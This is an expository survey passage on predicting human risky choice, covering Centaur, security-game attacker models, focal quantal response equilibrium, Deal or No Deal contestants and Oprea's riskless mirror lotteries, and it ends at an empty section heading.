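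Behavioural theory helps less in predicting choices when options are described without numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studied options described in phrases, such as one praised for its consistency but said to lack any surprisingly high reward. Machine-learning models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than theory-driven models. BEAST and CPT both need probabilities and amounts as input, so researchers have to guess them from a verbal description.

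### A language model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Centaur to predict human behaviour across many kinds of task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text that includes choices13k and the CPC18 problems. They scored Centaur by the log-likelihood it gave to people's responses, and report that it predicted participants held out from training better than existing cognitive models, including prospect theory for risky choices.

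The squared errors above measure how well a model predicts the share of a group choosing each gamble, whereas log-likelihood on single responses also rewards a model for telling people apart. A language model can pick up a person's habits from a transcript of their earlier choices. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite habits, it could learn from a person's first choice which group they belonged to and predict the rest of their choices almost perfectly.

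Prospect theory with one set of parameters for everyone could not adapt to a person's earlier choices, even if the theory described each person perfectly. A fair comparison would let its parameters adapt to the same earlier choices that Centaur sees, for example with the hierarchical or mixture models that researchers already use for laboratory lotteries. A higher log-likelihood for Centaur is good evidence that it predicts individual responses well, but much weaker evidence that people value gambles in a way CPT does not describe.

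Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, arguing in part that its internal representations became more similar to human ones during training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about treating this as a sign that the model and people share mechanisms.

The mixture of theories and the unrestricted network predict choices in choices13k about equally well, but they use very different calculations, so accurate prediction can't show which calculation people perform. A model that reproduces the answers of careless online workers will also predict other such workers' answers well, even if it doesn't capture how people choose when the stakes are higher.

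Asking a language model to explain its predictions doesn't solve this problem. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that led to accurate predictions on choices13k, then listed the psychological mechanisms that appeared in its explanations of at least ten problems. The list has dozens of items, including the underweighting of small probabilities, the near-miss effect and social norms. It also includes delay discounting, the tendency to value later rewards less, although the choices13k gambles don't involve choosing between earlier and later rewards.

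## Attackers choosing among guarded targets

In a security game, a defender uses a model of the attacker's choices to decide where to put guards, so a bad prediction can put them in the wrong places. There are too few guards to cover every target, so the defender sets the probability that each target is guarded. An attacker who has learned these probabilities, perhaps by watching, then picks one target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. Systems based on such games have scheduled police patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and Coast Guard patrols at US ports. The early systems assumed that attackers always choose the target with the highest expected reward.

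### Eight gates and three guards

Yang and colleagues tested that assumption with an online game modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Players chose one of eight gates, knowing that guards stood behind three of them. For each gate, the screen showed the probability of a guard, the reward if there was no guard and the penalty if there was one. For example, a gate with a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 points and a penalty of 3 has an expected reward of 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 ≈ 1.5 points.

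To calibrate the models, 80 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 35 versions of the game, each pairing one of seven payoff structures (sets of rewards and penalties) with one of five defences. Maximum likelihood gave θ = 0.55 per point for quantal response, the name for the noisy-rational model in games. For prospect theory, the grid search of 320,000 settings gave α = 1, β = 0.6, λ = 2.2 and γ = 0.6. Yang and colleagues also used published parameters, with α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and γ = 0.64 for both gains and losses. Each gate offers one gain and one loss, so the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory give the same weights here.

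New players then faced 70 versions, with ten defences for each of the same seven payoff structures. Each person played 40 versions, earned a cent per point and saw no results until the end. The paper reports 80 to 91 players per version, but the published shares for one payoff structure are more consistent with 60.

### What each defence achieved

The defences based on quantal response did best overall. In all seven payoff structures, they beat the defence designed for an attacker who always maximises prospect-theory value. With the published parameters, the differences were significant in all seven, though one comparison reached only the 10% level. With the fitted parameters, they were significant in six.

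A defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker can fail against human players. In one game, such a defence spread the guards so that the expected reward for attacking was between 1.60 and 1.71 points at all eight gates. The calculation behind it assumes that an attacker facing tied gates chooses the one that is best for the defender. Here that was gate 6, where an attack would gain the defender an average of 2.7 points. But only 23% of players chose gate 6, while 36% chose gate 8, where the defender lost an average of 4.0 points. Over all the players' choices, the defender lost 1.6 points per game.

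Yang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the new players' choices. The table gives the share of players who chose the gate each model ranked first, and the distance between the predicted and observed shares of players choosing each gate. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors across the eight gates, so lower is better.

| Model | Players choosing the top-ranked gate | Distance from observed shares |
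|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, no noise | 33% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, no noise, published parameters | 29% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, no noise, fitted parameters | 29% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, θ = 0.55 | 33% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response with a bonus for the least guarded gate | 35% | 0.21 |

Quantal response and noiseless expected reward rank the gates identically, so they have the same hit rate. Adding noise cut the distance from 0.76 to 0.22, while switching between the two noiseless theories changed it by only 0.05.

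The test games may account for part of the four-point gap in hit rate between expected reward and prospect theory. A defence against a noiseless attacker makes several gates almost equally good for that attacker, so the gate the attacker's model ranks first is nearly arbitrary. Four of the ten defences assumed an attacker who followed prospect theory, so prospect theory had more of these near-ties.

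### Noise was missing from prospect theory

These results don't show that noise is a better explanation than risk awareness, because the models differed both in how attackers valued gates and in whether they made errors. The quantal-response attacker valued gates by expected reward and made errors, while the prospect-theory attacker distorted rewards and probabilities and made no errors.

A noiseless model's log-likelihood is minus infinity if even one player departs from its prediction, and 71% of players departed from the prediction of prospect theory. Any noisy model would have the same infinite advantage over any noiseless one, whatever their value functions and weighting curves.

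Even a crude noise rule removes most of the gap. Suppose prospect theory's top-ranked gate gets a 29% chance and the other seven split the remaining 71% equally. The theory's average log-likelihood is then about −1.98 per choice. The same rule applied to expected reward, with a 33% hit rate, gives −1.94, and random choice gives −2.08.

Two of the other defences help to separate noise from value. Both allowed the attacker to choose any gate whose value was close to the best, and protected the defender against the worst of those choices. One of them, COBRA, measured value by expected reward and also allowed for a bias in how people read the guards' probabilities. The other used prospect theory. The published guard probabilities and choice shares give the defender's average score over the seven payoff structures:

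| How the attacker values gates | Always takes the best gate | May take any gate close to the best | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Prospect theory, published parameters | −1.3 | −0.6 | Not tested |

Allowing for errors improved both defences by a similar amount, while the choice of value theory made little difference. A fair comparison also needs the risk-aware model, prospect theory with a softmax, which is missing here.

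Applying quantal response to prospect-theory values could have done well, judging by the game with eight nearly equal gates. With the published parameters, the two most popular gates, 8 and 6, have prospect-theory values of 0.56 and 0.12, and all the others are negative. With θ = 0.55, quantal response alone predicts 12% or 13% for every gate and has a KL divergence of 0.37. Applying the same θ to the prospect-theory values gives 26% for gate 8, 20% for gate 6 and a KL divergence of 0.18. However, 17% of players chose gate 1, which had the largest prize, and the risk-aware model predicts only 6%. This game is also a favourable test for prospect theory, because the defence had removed nearly all the differences in expected reward.

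Researchers have often studied noise and distortion separately. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) studies quantal errors, noting that the earlier behavioural work it builds on considered only prospect-theory attitudes. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) also applies quantal response to security.

### Using KL divergence to choose the games

Yang and colleagues used KL divergence before they collected any choices, to find games in which the models recommended different defences. They generated 1,000 random payoff structures and sorted them into four clusters by features such as the average ratio of the attacker's reward to the penalty. For each structure, they calculated five defences and measured the distance between every pair:

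D(x, y) = KL(x, y) + KL(y, x) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ) ln(xᵢ / yᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the probabilities that the two defences guard gate i. Each defence's probabilities add up to three, the number of guards, so they are not a probability distribution over the gates. The formula still works as a distance because none of its terms can be negative, and it is zero only when the defences are identical. If one defence guards a gate 7% of the time and the other guards it 38% of the time, that gate adds 0.52 to the distance. A gate with probabilities of 53% and 58% adds 0.005.

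For each structure, the five defences give ten pairwise distances. Yang and colleagues discarded structures whose average or smallest distance fell below a threshold, which left about 250. They then took the structure closest to the centre of each cluster, which gave four of the seven structures. The other three came from an earlier study and all belonged to the same cluster.

This makes good use of a limited number of participants, because a game in which every model recommends the same defence can't show which model is best. But the size of a model's advantage in games chosen for disagreement is weak evidence of its size in typical games. The method also compares recommended defences, although comparing predicted attacks would test models of choice more directly. KL divergence would have been hard to use for that comparison, because it is infinite between two noiseless models that predict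 different gates.

In a second round of selection, Yang and colleagues tested a version of quantal response that adds a bonus of 0.77 to the least guarded gate's exponent, which multiplies the predicted odds of an attack there by about 2.2. They chose four payoff structures from those in which the bonus changed the defence most, and 80 people played them. In two of the structures, the ordinary quantal-response defence gave the least guarded gate little protection even though the defender would lose many points from a successful attack there. The new defence did significantly better in those two. There was no significant difference in the other two, where the defender lost only one point from an attack on that gate.

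In one of these cases, the gate had a 17% chance of a guard and offered a reward of only 1 point. Ordinary quantal response predicted that 5% of players would choose it, but 11% did. Adding the bonus raised the prediction to 9%. The best quantal-response model therefore includes a preference for likely success that expected reward does not capture. Yang and colleagues say a theory with distorted probabilities inspired the model.

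### Softmax over subjective features

Some choices in the gate game contradict both expected reward and prospect theory. In one version, gates 6 and 8 were never guarded and each paid 1 point, so they were worth the same under either theory. Yet 24 of 90 players chose gate 8 and only 7 chose gate 6. If those 31 players had picked between the two at random, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 300.

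The most likely reason is that the screen showed a penalty of 10 points for gate 6 and 3 for gate 8, although nobody could have incurred either. In another version, two unguarded gates had the same reward and penalty, and their shares were almost equal, at 15% and 17%.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed a model that can produce this pattern. It replaces expected reward with a weighted sum of what the player sees:

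score = w₁ × chance of a guard + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

A softmax converts the scores into choice probabilities, and the three weights are estimated by maximum likelihood. The model never multiplies a probability by an outcome, so it predicts that a large penalty deters people equally whether the chance of a guard is 0% or 90%. This may resemble how people compare eight gates quickly, though it isn't a sensible way to evaluate a gamble.

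The new model was a response to MATCH, a method that limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker departs from the best target, without predicting attacks. Yang (2014) reports in *Human Adversaries in Security Games* that MATCH had significantly outperformed quantal-response defences, even when researchers had plenty of data for fitting θ. Nguyen and colleagues found that defences based on the new model, which uses weighted features, could beat MATCH. They also tested security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than the online workers. Against the experts, the feature-based defence still beat one that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was more limited.

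### Stealing stars from metro stations

Abbasi, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, combined the feature model with prospect theory. Their online game imitated theft on a metro system. Players travelled between six stations and collected between 2 and 10 stars at each visit. If one of the two patrolling officers was there, they got no stars but faced no further penalty. Players knew how much time the officers spent at each station on average, but saw an officer only when they met one.

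Travel used up part of a limited time budget, and each visit had a 10% chance of ending the game. The analysis covered 167 people who passed two test games and then played four main ones. They earned $1 plus a cent per star. Abbasi and colleagues fitted the models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. They proposed ten models but scored nine, because the best fit of the tenth was identical to another model.

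The table shows seven of the nine. Root-mean-square error measures the difference between predicted and observed shares of moves between stations. The last column is the total absolute error divided by the total of the observed shares.

| Model | AIC | Root-mean-square error | Relative absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on expected reward | 8,801 | 0.187 | 0.79 |
| Ratio rule on expected reward | 8,748 | 0.180 | 0.75 |
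| Ratio rule with probability weighting | 8,623 | 0.178 | 0.74 |
| Softmax over features | 8,461 | 0.175 | 0.72 |
| Features, with separate weights when an officer is in view | 8,443 | 0.170 | 0.71 |
| The same, with probability weighting | 8,364 | 0.164 | 0.68 |
| The same, with probability weighting and a value function | 8,362 | 0.164 | 0.68 |

The features were the station's stars, the officers' average presence, the distance and the number of connections. In the simplest feature model, ten extra percentage points of officer presence deterred players as much as 1.2 fewer stars at any station. The same increase would lower the expected reward by one star at a 10-star station but by only 0.2 at a 2-star station. Each extra unit of distance counted as much as 1.8 stars.

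Most of the improvement came from the features. Probability weighting added less, and its contribution is less certain than the AIC scores suggest. The best model significantly outperformed the softmax on expected reward (p = 0.005), but not the simplest feature model (p = 0.34) or the version with separate weights (p = 0.43). AIC treats every move as independent, but each player made many moves, so a small difference between models can look decisive.

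Abbasi and colleagues also conclude that players distorted probabilities in exactly the opposite way from prospect theory. Their weighting curve is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ sets the height and is not the loss parameter used earlier. In the feature model with probability weighting, the best fit was δ = 3.4 and γ = 1.6, which underweights small probabilities. But the ratio-rule model had δ = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, which overweights them. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention this difference.

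| Chance of an officer | 1992 curve for losses | Curve in the feature model | Curve in the ratio-rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Only the ratio-rule model uses its curve to weight an outcome, as prospect theory does. In the feature model, the curve describes how strongly the chance of an officer deters players, regardless of how many stars are at stake. A very low chance might have little effect because players ignore it. The best-fitting model does have the reversed shape, but that is weak evidence about how people weight probabilities in a gamble.

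The value function has a similar problem. It counts a move from a 10-star station to a 2-star station as a loss of 8, even though the player keeps every star already collected and may gain two more. The fitted λ of 0.4 therefore doesn't show that people care less about losing money than about winning it.

### When neither side knows the odds

In the gate game, players saw the guards' probabilities, but when both sides choose at the same time, a model has to predict both sides' choices. A quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, does this by requiring the two predictions to be consistent with each other. Each player chooses by a softmax on expected reward, which is calculated from the other player's actual choice probabilities.

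Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examine games in which this prediction fails. One comes from an experiment by Goeree and Holt. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's, in units of ten cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4.4, 4 | 4, 8 |
| Down | 4, 8 | 8, 4 |

In the experiment, 92% of row players chose Down and 80% of column players chose Left. Given those shares, Down was worth 4.80 to a row player and Up was worth 4.32. With a difference of only 0.48, a 92% share implies θ = 5.1. For column players, Left was worth 3.36 more than Right, so an 80% share implies θ = 0.41, and no single θ can match both shares.

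A curved utility of money can't solve this. If g is the difference in utility between a payoff of 8 and one of 4, Down's advantage for a row player is at most 0.2g, because only 20% of column players chose Right. Left's advantage for a column player is 0.92g − 0.08g = 0.84g. With a shared θ and utility curve, the row players' log-odds can be at most 0.24 times the column players', but the observed ratio was 1.76. Probability weighting with γ = 0.61 raises the limit to about 0.46, which is still far too low.

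Kovach and Tserenjigmid instead add a bonus to "focal" strategies, meaning those that stand out. They treat Down as focal in this game. In a companion game, the payoff of 4.4 rises to 32, which makes Up focal, and 96% of row players chose Up. An ordinary equilibrium fitted to both games, with θ = 0.63, predicts 65% for Down in the first game and 79% for Up in the second. Adding one bonus shared by both games raises the predictions to 93% and 95% and lowers AIC from 89.3 to 73.4.

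The bonus affects the model's predictions more than expected reward does. Its fitted size is 5.5 units, or 55 cents, while the row players' actual difference in expected reward was about 5 cents in the first game and 11 cents in the second. The model would explain little if researchers could choose the focal strategies after seeing the results, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid also give a rule based only on payoffs. A strategy is focal if its maximum possible regret is no more than the average maximum regret across all the player's strategies.

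When each player has two strategies, this rule picks the one with the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. Row players who wrongly expected their opponents to choose at random would favour the same strategies. The bonus could therefore reflect mistaken beliefs about the opponent instead of salience or fear of regret.

Risk attitudes remain a possible explanation in some other games. Kovach and Tserenjigmid discuss an attacker-defender game from Holt and Palfrey in which 59% of defenders chose a strategy with an expected loss of 5.35 over one with an expected loss of 5.32. They say an ordinary equilibrium could match this only with extreme risk aversion. But the two losses are almost equal, and cumulative prospect theory with its 1992 parameters ranks the majority's choice higher.

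Loss aversion explains choices less well in a game named after the economist David Kreps. In that game, 67% of column players chose a strategy that is not part of any Nash equilibrium (where each player's choice is a best reply to the other's). The strategy paid a safe 3 units, while each alternative could lead to a loss. When Goeree and Holt added $3 to every payoff so that nobody could lose money, the share fell only to 64%. The regret rule correctly marks this strategy as focal, but it also marks another that only 8% chose in the first version and 12% in the second, and it leaves out one that about a quarter chose in both.

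## Contestants on Deal or No Deal

A single choice on the television show Deal or No Deal can be worth more than €100,000, whereas a successful attack in the gate game earned a player a few cents. In the Dutch version of the show, 26 sealed briefcases hold prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. The contestant picks one case to keep, still sealed, and opens six of the others. A "banker" then offers to buy the contestant's case. The contestant can say "Deal" and take the money, which ends the game, or say "No Deal" and open more cases, which narrows down what their own case could hold, before getting a new offer. Anyone who refuses all nine offers wins whatever is in their case.

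The banker doesn't know which prize is in which case, so contestants can't learn what their case holds from the offers. The offers usually start below 10% of the average remaining prize and rise to about 100% in the last rounds.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the games of 51 Dutch, 47 German and 53 American contestants. The average prize at the start was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €25,000 in Germany and €105,000 in the United States.

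### Fitting the two models

The first model is expected utility with noise. Its utility curve has three parameters, one of which is the contestant's wealth. To value "No Deal", Post and colleagues assumed that contestants look one round ahead. The model lists every set of prizes that could remain after the next round, predicts the banker's offer for each set and averages the utilities of those offers. If the banker offers a fraction b of the average prize in round r, the predicted fraction in the next round is

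b + (1 − b) × ρ^(9 − r)

where ρ is between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the series. At ρ = 0.8, for example, an offer of 60% in round 5 leads to one of 76% in round 6.

The probability of refusing the offer is

P(No Deal) = Φ((C − S) / (σ × D))

Here C is the average utility of continuing, S is the utility of the current offer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. D is the standard deviation of the utilities of the possible next offers, so the noise grows with the difficulty of the choice. A small σ has the same role as a large θ.

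The second model is a version of prospect theory with the same noise and the same one-round horizon. It uses true probabilities and one exponent, α, for both gains and losses. Its reference point depends on the contestant's luck so far:

reference point = offer × (k₀ + k₁ × recent change + k₂ × change since the start)

Each change is the current average prize minus an earlier average, divided by the current average. The recent change uses the average from two rounds earlier. When k₁ and k₂ are negative, the reference point lags, staying high after bad luck and low after good luck. The model also keeps it within the range of possible next offers.

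The Dutch estimates were k₀ = 0.474, k₁ = −0.285 and k₂ = −0.028. Suppose the average prize was €400,000 at the start, €100,000 two rounds ago and €50,000 now. As multiples of the current average, the changes are −1 over the last two rounds and −7 since the start, which puts the reference point at 96% of the current offer. If the average had never changed, the reference point would be 47% of the offer.

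Post and colleagues fitted both models by maximum likelihood to every decision from the second round on. The table shows the average log-likelihood per decision and, in brackets, the share of decisions predicted correctly. The scores for expected reward come from the published likelihood ratios, and the first and last rows come from the counts of accepted and refused offers.

| Model | Free parameters | Netherlands | Germany | United States |
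|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance of "Deal" in every decision | 1 | −0.544 (77%) | −0.340 (89%) | −0.395 (87%) |
| Expected reward with noise | 1 | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Expected utility with noise | 4 | −0.365 (76%) | −0.340 (85%) | −0.260 (89%) |
| Prospect theory, moving reference point | 6 | −0.309 (85%) | −0.303 (89%) | −0.228 (91%) |
| Each round's own share of "Deal" | 8 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

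In each country, prospect theory's total log-likelihood is 11 or 12 units higher than expected utility's. This is enough to justify two extra parameters under both AIC and BIC.

The shares of correct predictions are less impressive, because contestants refused most offers. Always predicting "No Deal" would have been right more often than expected utility in the Netherlands and Germany. In Germany, a model that uses only the round number, and not the prizes or the offer, also has a higher log-likelihood than prospect theory. It benefits from hindsight, since no German contestant accepted an offer before round 5. But its score shows that prospect theory can beat expected utility and still be far from the best description of when people stop.

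### After bad luck and good luck

To see where expected utility fails, Post and colleagues sorted the decisions by luck. They counted a contestant as a loser if the average prize would be among the lowest third for that round even after the best possible next case. A winner's average would be among the highest third even after the worst possible next case. The share of offers accepted was:

| | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
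|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Losers accepted least often, even though the banker made them relatively generous offers, and winners also accepted less often than the neutral group. A fixed utility of money could explain the losers' choices if people are less cautious when they play for smaller amounts. But the same curve would make winners, who play for larger amounts, accept more often than the neutral group. The fitted curves predict that both losers and winners stop earlier than they did.

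The evidence is much stronger for bad luck than for good luck. Across the three countries, losers accepted 8% of offers, the neutral group 21% and winners 16%. If every decision were independent, a gap like that between winners and the neutral group would arise by chance about one time in six. Post and colleagues also fitted expected utility to each group separately, and report that winners were less risk-averse than the neutral group in every country. But their American estimates mostly imply that winners were more risk-averse. Under the fitted utility curves, an even chance of €100,000 or nothing is worth 65% of its average payoff to winners, compared with 86% to the neutral group.

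Two contestants show how much risk people will take. Frank, from the Netherlands, had an average remaining prize of €102,006 until he opened the case with €500,000, which cut the average to €2,508. In the last round he refused €6,000 for an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and won €10. Susanne, from Germany, had eliminated all the small prizes by the last round. She refused €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000, and won €150,000.

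With the published parameters, expected utility gives Frank's last refusal a probability of 28%, and prospect theory gives it 76%. For Susanne's last refusal, the probabilities are 34% and 52%.

### One round with four reference points

An invented last round shows how the reference point produces such refusals. Two prizes remain, €20,000 and €80,000, and the banker offers their average, €50,000. The table varies only the reference point, keeping α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and undistorted probabilities, and measures money in thousands of euros.

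| Reference point | Value of the offer | Value of playing on | Lowest offer worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 31.3 | 30.6 | €48,800 |
| €20,000 | 19.9 | 18.4 | €47,300 |
| €50,000 | 0 | −12.5 | €43,000 |
| €80,000 | −44.9 | −41.3 | €52,700 |

A contestant who has got used to the idea of €50,000 sees playing on as an even chance of gaining or losing €30,000. Loss aversion makes that unattractive, so they would accept any offer above €43,000. An unlucky contestant who still hopes for €80,000 sees a €50,000 offer as a certain loss of €30,000, and playing on as an even chance of losing €60,000 or nothing. Under the value function, a doubled loss is less than twice as bad, so this contestant refuses a fair offer and plays on.

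Good luck has a weaker effect. A contestant whose reference point has stayed at €20,000 sees only gains and needs an offer of at least €47,300, compared with €43,000 in the neutral case, but would still accept the fair offer.

A risk-aware model with its reference point fixed at zero can't explain Frank's choice. Every prize is then a gain, so λ has no effect, and any α below 1 makes an even chance worth less than its average. Adding the 1992 weighting curve lowers the value further. The model also makes the same prediction for everyone who faces the same prizes and offer, whatever happened to them earlier. To predict the difference between losers and neutral contestants, it needs the history of the game as an input.

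### Later offers and the enjoyment of playing

A contestant who refuses an offer also keeps the chance of a better one. In *Risk aversion in game shows*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) warn that the sequential decisions in most game shows confound conclusions about people's attitudes to risk.

Korsos and Polson (2011), in *Analyzing Risky Choices*, give an example with remaining prizes of $750, $500 and $25 and an offer of $241. The contestant has a logarithmic utility of money, and later offers follow the formula from the show's online version. If the contestant considers only the three prizes, "No Deal" is worth the same to them as a sure $211, so they should accept the offer. "No Deal" is worth $301 if they consider the next offer, and $319 if they plan for every later choice. In both cases they should refuse, so refusing is consistent with a fixed dislike of risk.

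The example also suggests that looking one round ahead, as in the models of Post and colleagues, captures most of the benefit of waiting. They report that their results hardly changed when they repeated the fits assuming that contestants plan to the end of the game.

Korsos and Polson found that all of Susanne's refusals except the last fit one constant level of risk aversion. They argue the same for Frank, who refused an offer of 105% of the average remaining prize in round 8. A mildly risk-averse person who knew that the next offer would be 120% could also have refused. But planning ahead can't explain either contestant's final refusal, because only the prize follows the last round.

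Korsos and Polson suggest that people refuse those offers because they enjoy being on the show. Susanne would need to value the last round at only €3,762, even at the highest level of risk aversion that fits her earlier choices. With logarithmic utility, Frank would need about €2,800, more than half of his average prize. A fixed amount of enjoyment would also matter most to losers, because they are playing for less money, so it could produce some of the same pattern without a reference point.

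### The same games for smaller prizes

Classroom experiments by Post and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. Two groups of 40 students in Rotterdam played with real money in front of an audience, using the prizes and offers from 40 Dutch episodes. The researchers divided the amounts by 10,000 for one group and by 1,000 for the other, so the average prize was about €40 in the first group and €400 in the second.

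Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average. If people's utility of money made them more cautious at higher stakes, the large-stakes group should have stopped earlier. Expected utility can fit both groups only with a different utility curve for each. An even chance of €100 or nothing is worth €29 under the small-stakes curve and €48 under the large-stakes curve, although the students came from the same population. Explaining the choices by enjoyment of the game has the same problem, since that enjoyment would have to be worth about ten times as much to the large-stakes group.

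The fitted prospect theory parameters were nearly the same for the small-stakes and large-stakes groups. When Post and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the students, the total log-likelihood fell by about one unit for prospect theory and five for expected utility. This is better evidence than the fits to the television data, because the experiment changed the stakes and kept the sequence of good and bad luck the same. Good luck again had little effect. In the small-stakes group, losers accepted 3% of offers, neutral players 21% and winners 19%.

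Baltussen, van den Assem and van Dolder (2016), in *Risky Choice in the Limelight*, later tested whether an audience affects risky choices. In two experiments, people were more risk-averse in front of an audience than when they chose anonymously, but earlier luck affected both groups in similar ways. Prospect theory with a moving reference point again explained the choices better than a flexible version of expected utility. According to a University of Nottingham summary, the reference points seemed to come from expectations that people had only partly updated.

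### Differences between contestants and countries

The contestants were not a random sample. American producers picked people partly for their looks and personality. Dutch finalists had passed up a prize worth at least €20,000 to stay in the contest, which probably removed some cautious people. This selection could affect average risk aversion, but it can't by itself explain a difference between lucky and unlucky contestants, because chance decides who is lucky.

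Contestants don't leave the game at random, though. In *Dual Criteria Decisions* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2012), only 39% of 461 British contestants reached the final choice, and they were presumably bolder than those who left. If cautious contestants leave as soon as they are doing well, the winners who remain will refuse many offers even if good luck has not changed anyone's attitude to risk. Post and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone in a country, so their models can't separate this selection effect from a change in attitude. The differences between people seem to be large, since *Decision making under risk in Deal or No Deal* (de Roos and Sarafidis, 2010) found considerable variation among 399 Australian contestants.

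Fitting each person separately isn't realistic either, because the 151 contestants made 890 decisions after the first round, or about six each. As Korsos and Polson point out, a refusal only puts an upper limit on a person's risk aversion, and an acceptance ends the game, so a single contestant's choices can't show that their risk aversion has fallen.

The moving reference point is also flexible enough to mask errors elsewhere in the model. When a contestant's luck has not changed, the reference point is 47% of the offer in the Netherlands, 110% in Germany and 116% in the United States. The estimate of λ is 2.4 in the Netherlands and 4.5 in the other two countries.

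For Susanne's last choice, the German parameters put her reference point at about €130,000, so the model treats the €125,000 offer as a loss rather than a gain she could gamble with. Her good luck had lowered the reference point from €137,000, which reduced the predicted chance of refusal from 68% to 52%. In her case, the part of the model meant to explain boldness after good luck makes refusal less likely.

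A good test would be to fit the model in one country and predict the choices in another. Post and colleagues report only how well the model fits the decisions they used to estimate it, but they have published their data, so other researchers could run this test.

Results from other countries differ on which parts of prospect theory are needed. Post and colleagues summarise two such studies. An analysis of the British show found no loss aversion under several plausible reference points. Bombardini and Trebbi's analysis of the Italian show, using expected utility, found moderate risk aversion overall, with contestants almost risk-neutral for small stakes and risk-averse for large ones. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2008), in *Risk Aversion When Gains Are Likely and Unlikely*, compared contestants who had a 20% chance of a large prize with others who had an 80% chance. The first group was no less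 risk-averse, which is evidence against the overweighting of small probabilities. In separate work, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna found that the ranking of the theories depends heavily on the assumed noise.

Contestants may also have a particular sum in mind. Andersen and colleagues fitted the British choices with a model in which people weigh both the gamble and their chance of reaching an income threshold. They found a clear role for the threshold, which works much like a reference point.

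A person with such a target may have good reason to gamble when they fall behind. *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* describes an experiment in which people had to earn a minimum amount within a limited number of choices. The best strategy in this situation can differ from maximising the expected reward of each choice, and people came close to the best strategy. A version of prospect theory whose reference point depended on the distance to the goal described their choices better than the alternative model. A model with a moving reference point can therefore predict choices well even when the person is sensibly pursuing a fixed goal.

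## Gambles with the risk removed

When drivers, tower builders or game-show contestants choose the option with the lower expected reward, a risk-aware model explains the choice by their attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this interpretation by asking people to value payments that involved no risk. If people distort the value of these payments in the same way as they do for gambles, a fitted weighting curve may partly measure how they cope with a complicated description.

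### Lotteries and their mirrors

In one of Oprea's tasks, the person sees 100 boxes, of which 90 contain $25 each and 10 are empty. If the boxes are a lottery, the computer opens one at random and pays what is inside. If they are a "mirror" of that lottery, the computer adds up the contents of all the boxes and pays a hundredth of the total, which is always $22.50.

Oprea measured how much each person valued a set of boxes by offering a list of choices between the boxes and a sure amount that rose in $1 steps, and noting where the person switched to the sure amount. Someone who values the lottery at $18 may dislike risk, but someone who gives the mirror the same value is making a mistake, because they would accept $19 in place of a certain $22.50.

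The main experiment had 184 online participants, and other versions brought the total to 673. Each person valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. The fourfold pattern appeared in both the lotteries and the mirrors. On average, people valued the 10% mirror of $25 at more than $2.50 and the 90% mirror at less than $22.50, and they made the same errors with losses. The pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the median difference between a person's two valuations was zero in all 12 tasks.

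Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in the gambles. In these tasks, people chose the prize that would make up for an even chance of losing $10. In the mirror version, half the boxes contain the prize, half contain a $10 loss, and the payment is the average across boxes, so a prize of $16 means a certain gain of $3. Someone who requires at least $18 turns down that $3 and gets nothing.

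People who showed these patterns strongly in mirrors also tended to show them strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of people as showing the patterns in mirrors and only 14% as showing them in lotteries alone.

Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the difficulty, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. In a group of 113 students who could earn five times as much, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. The mirrors also resembled the lotteries less, with a fourfold pattern 82% as strong and loss aversion 54% as strong. Replacing the list of choices with another standard method of asking for valuations changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

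### Confusion or carelessness

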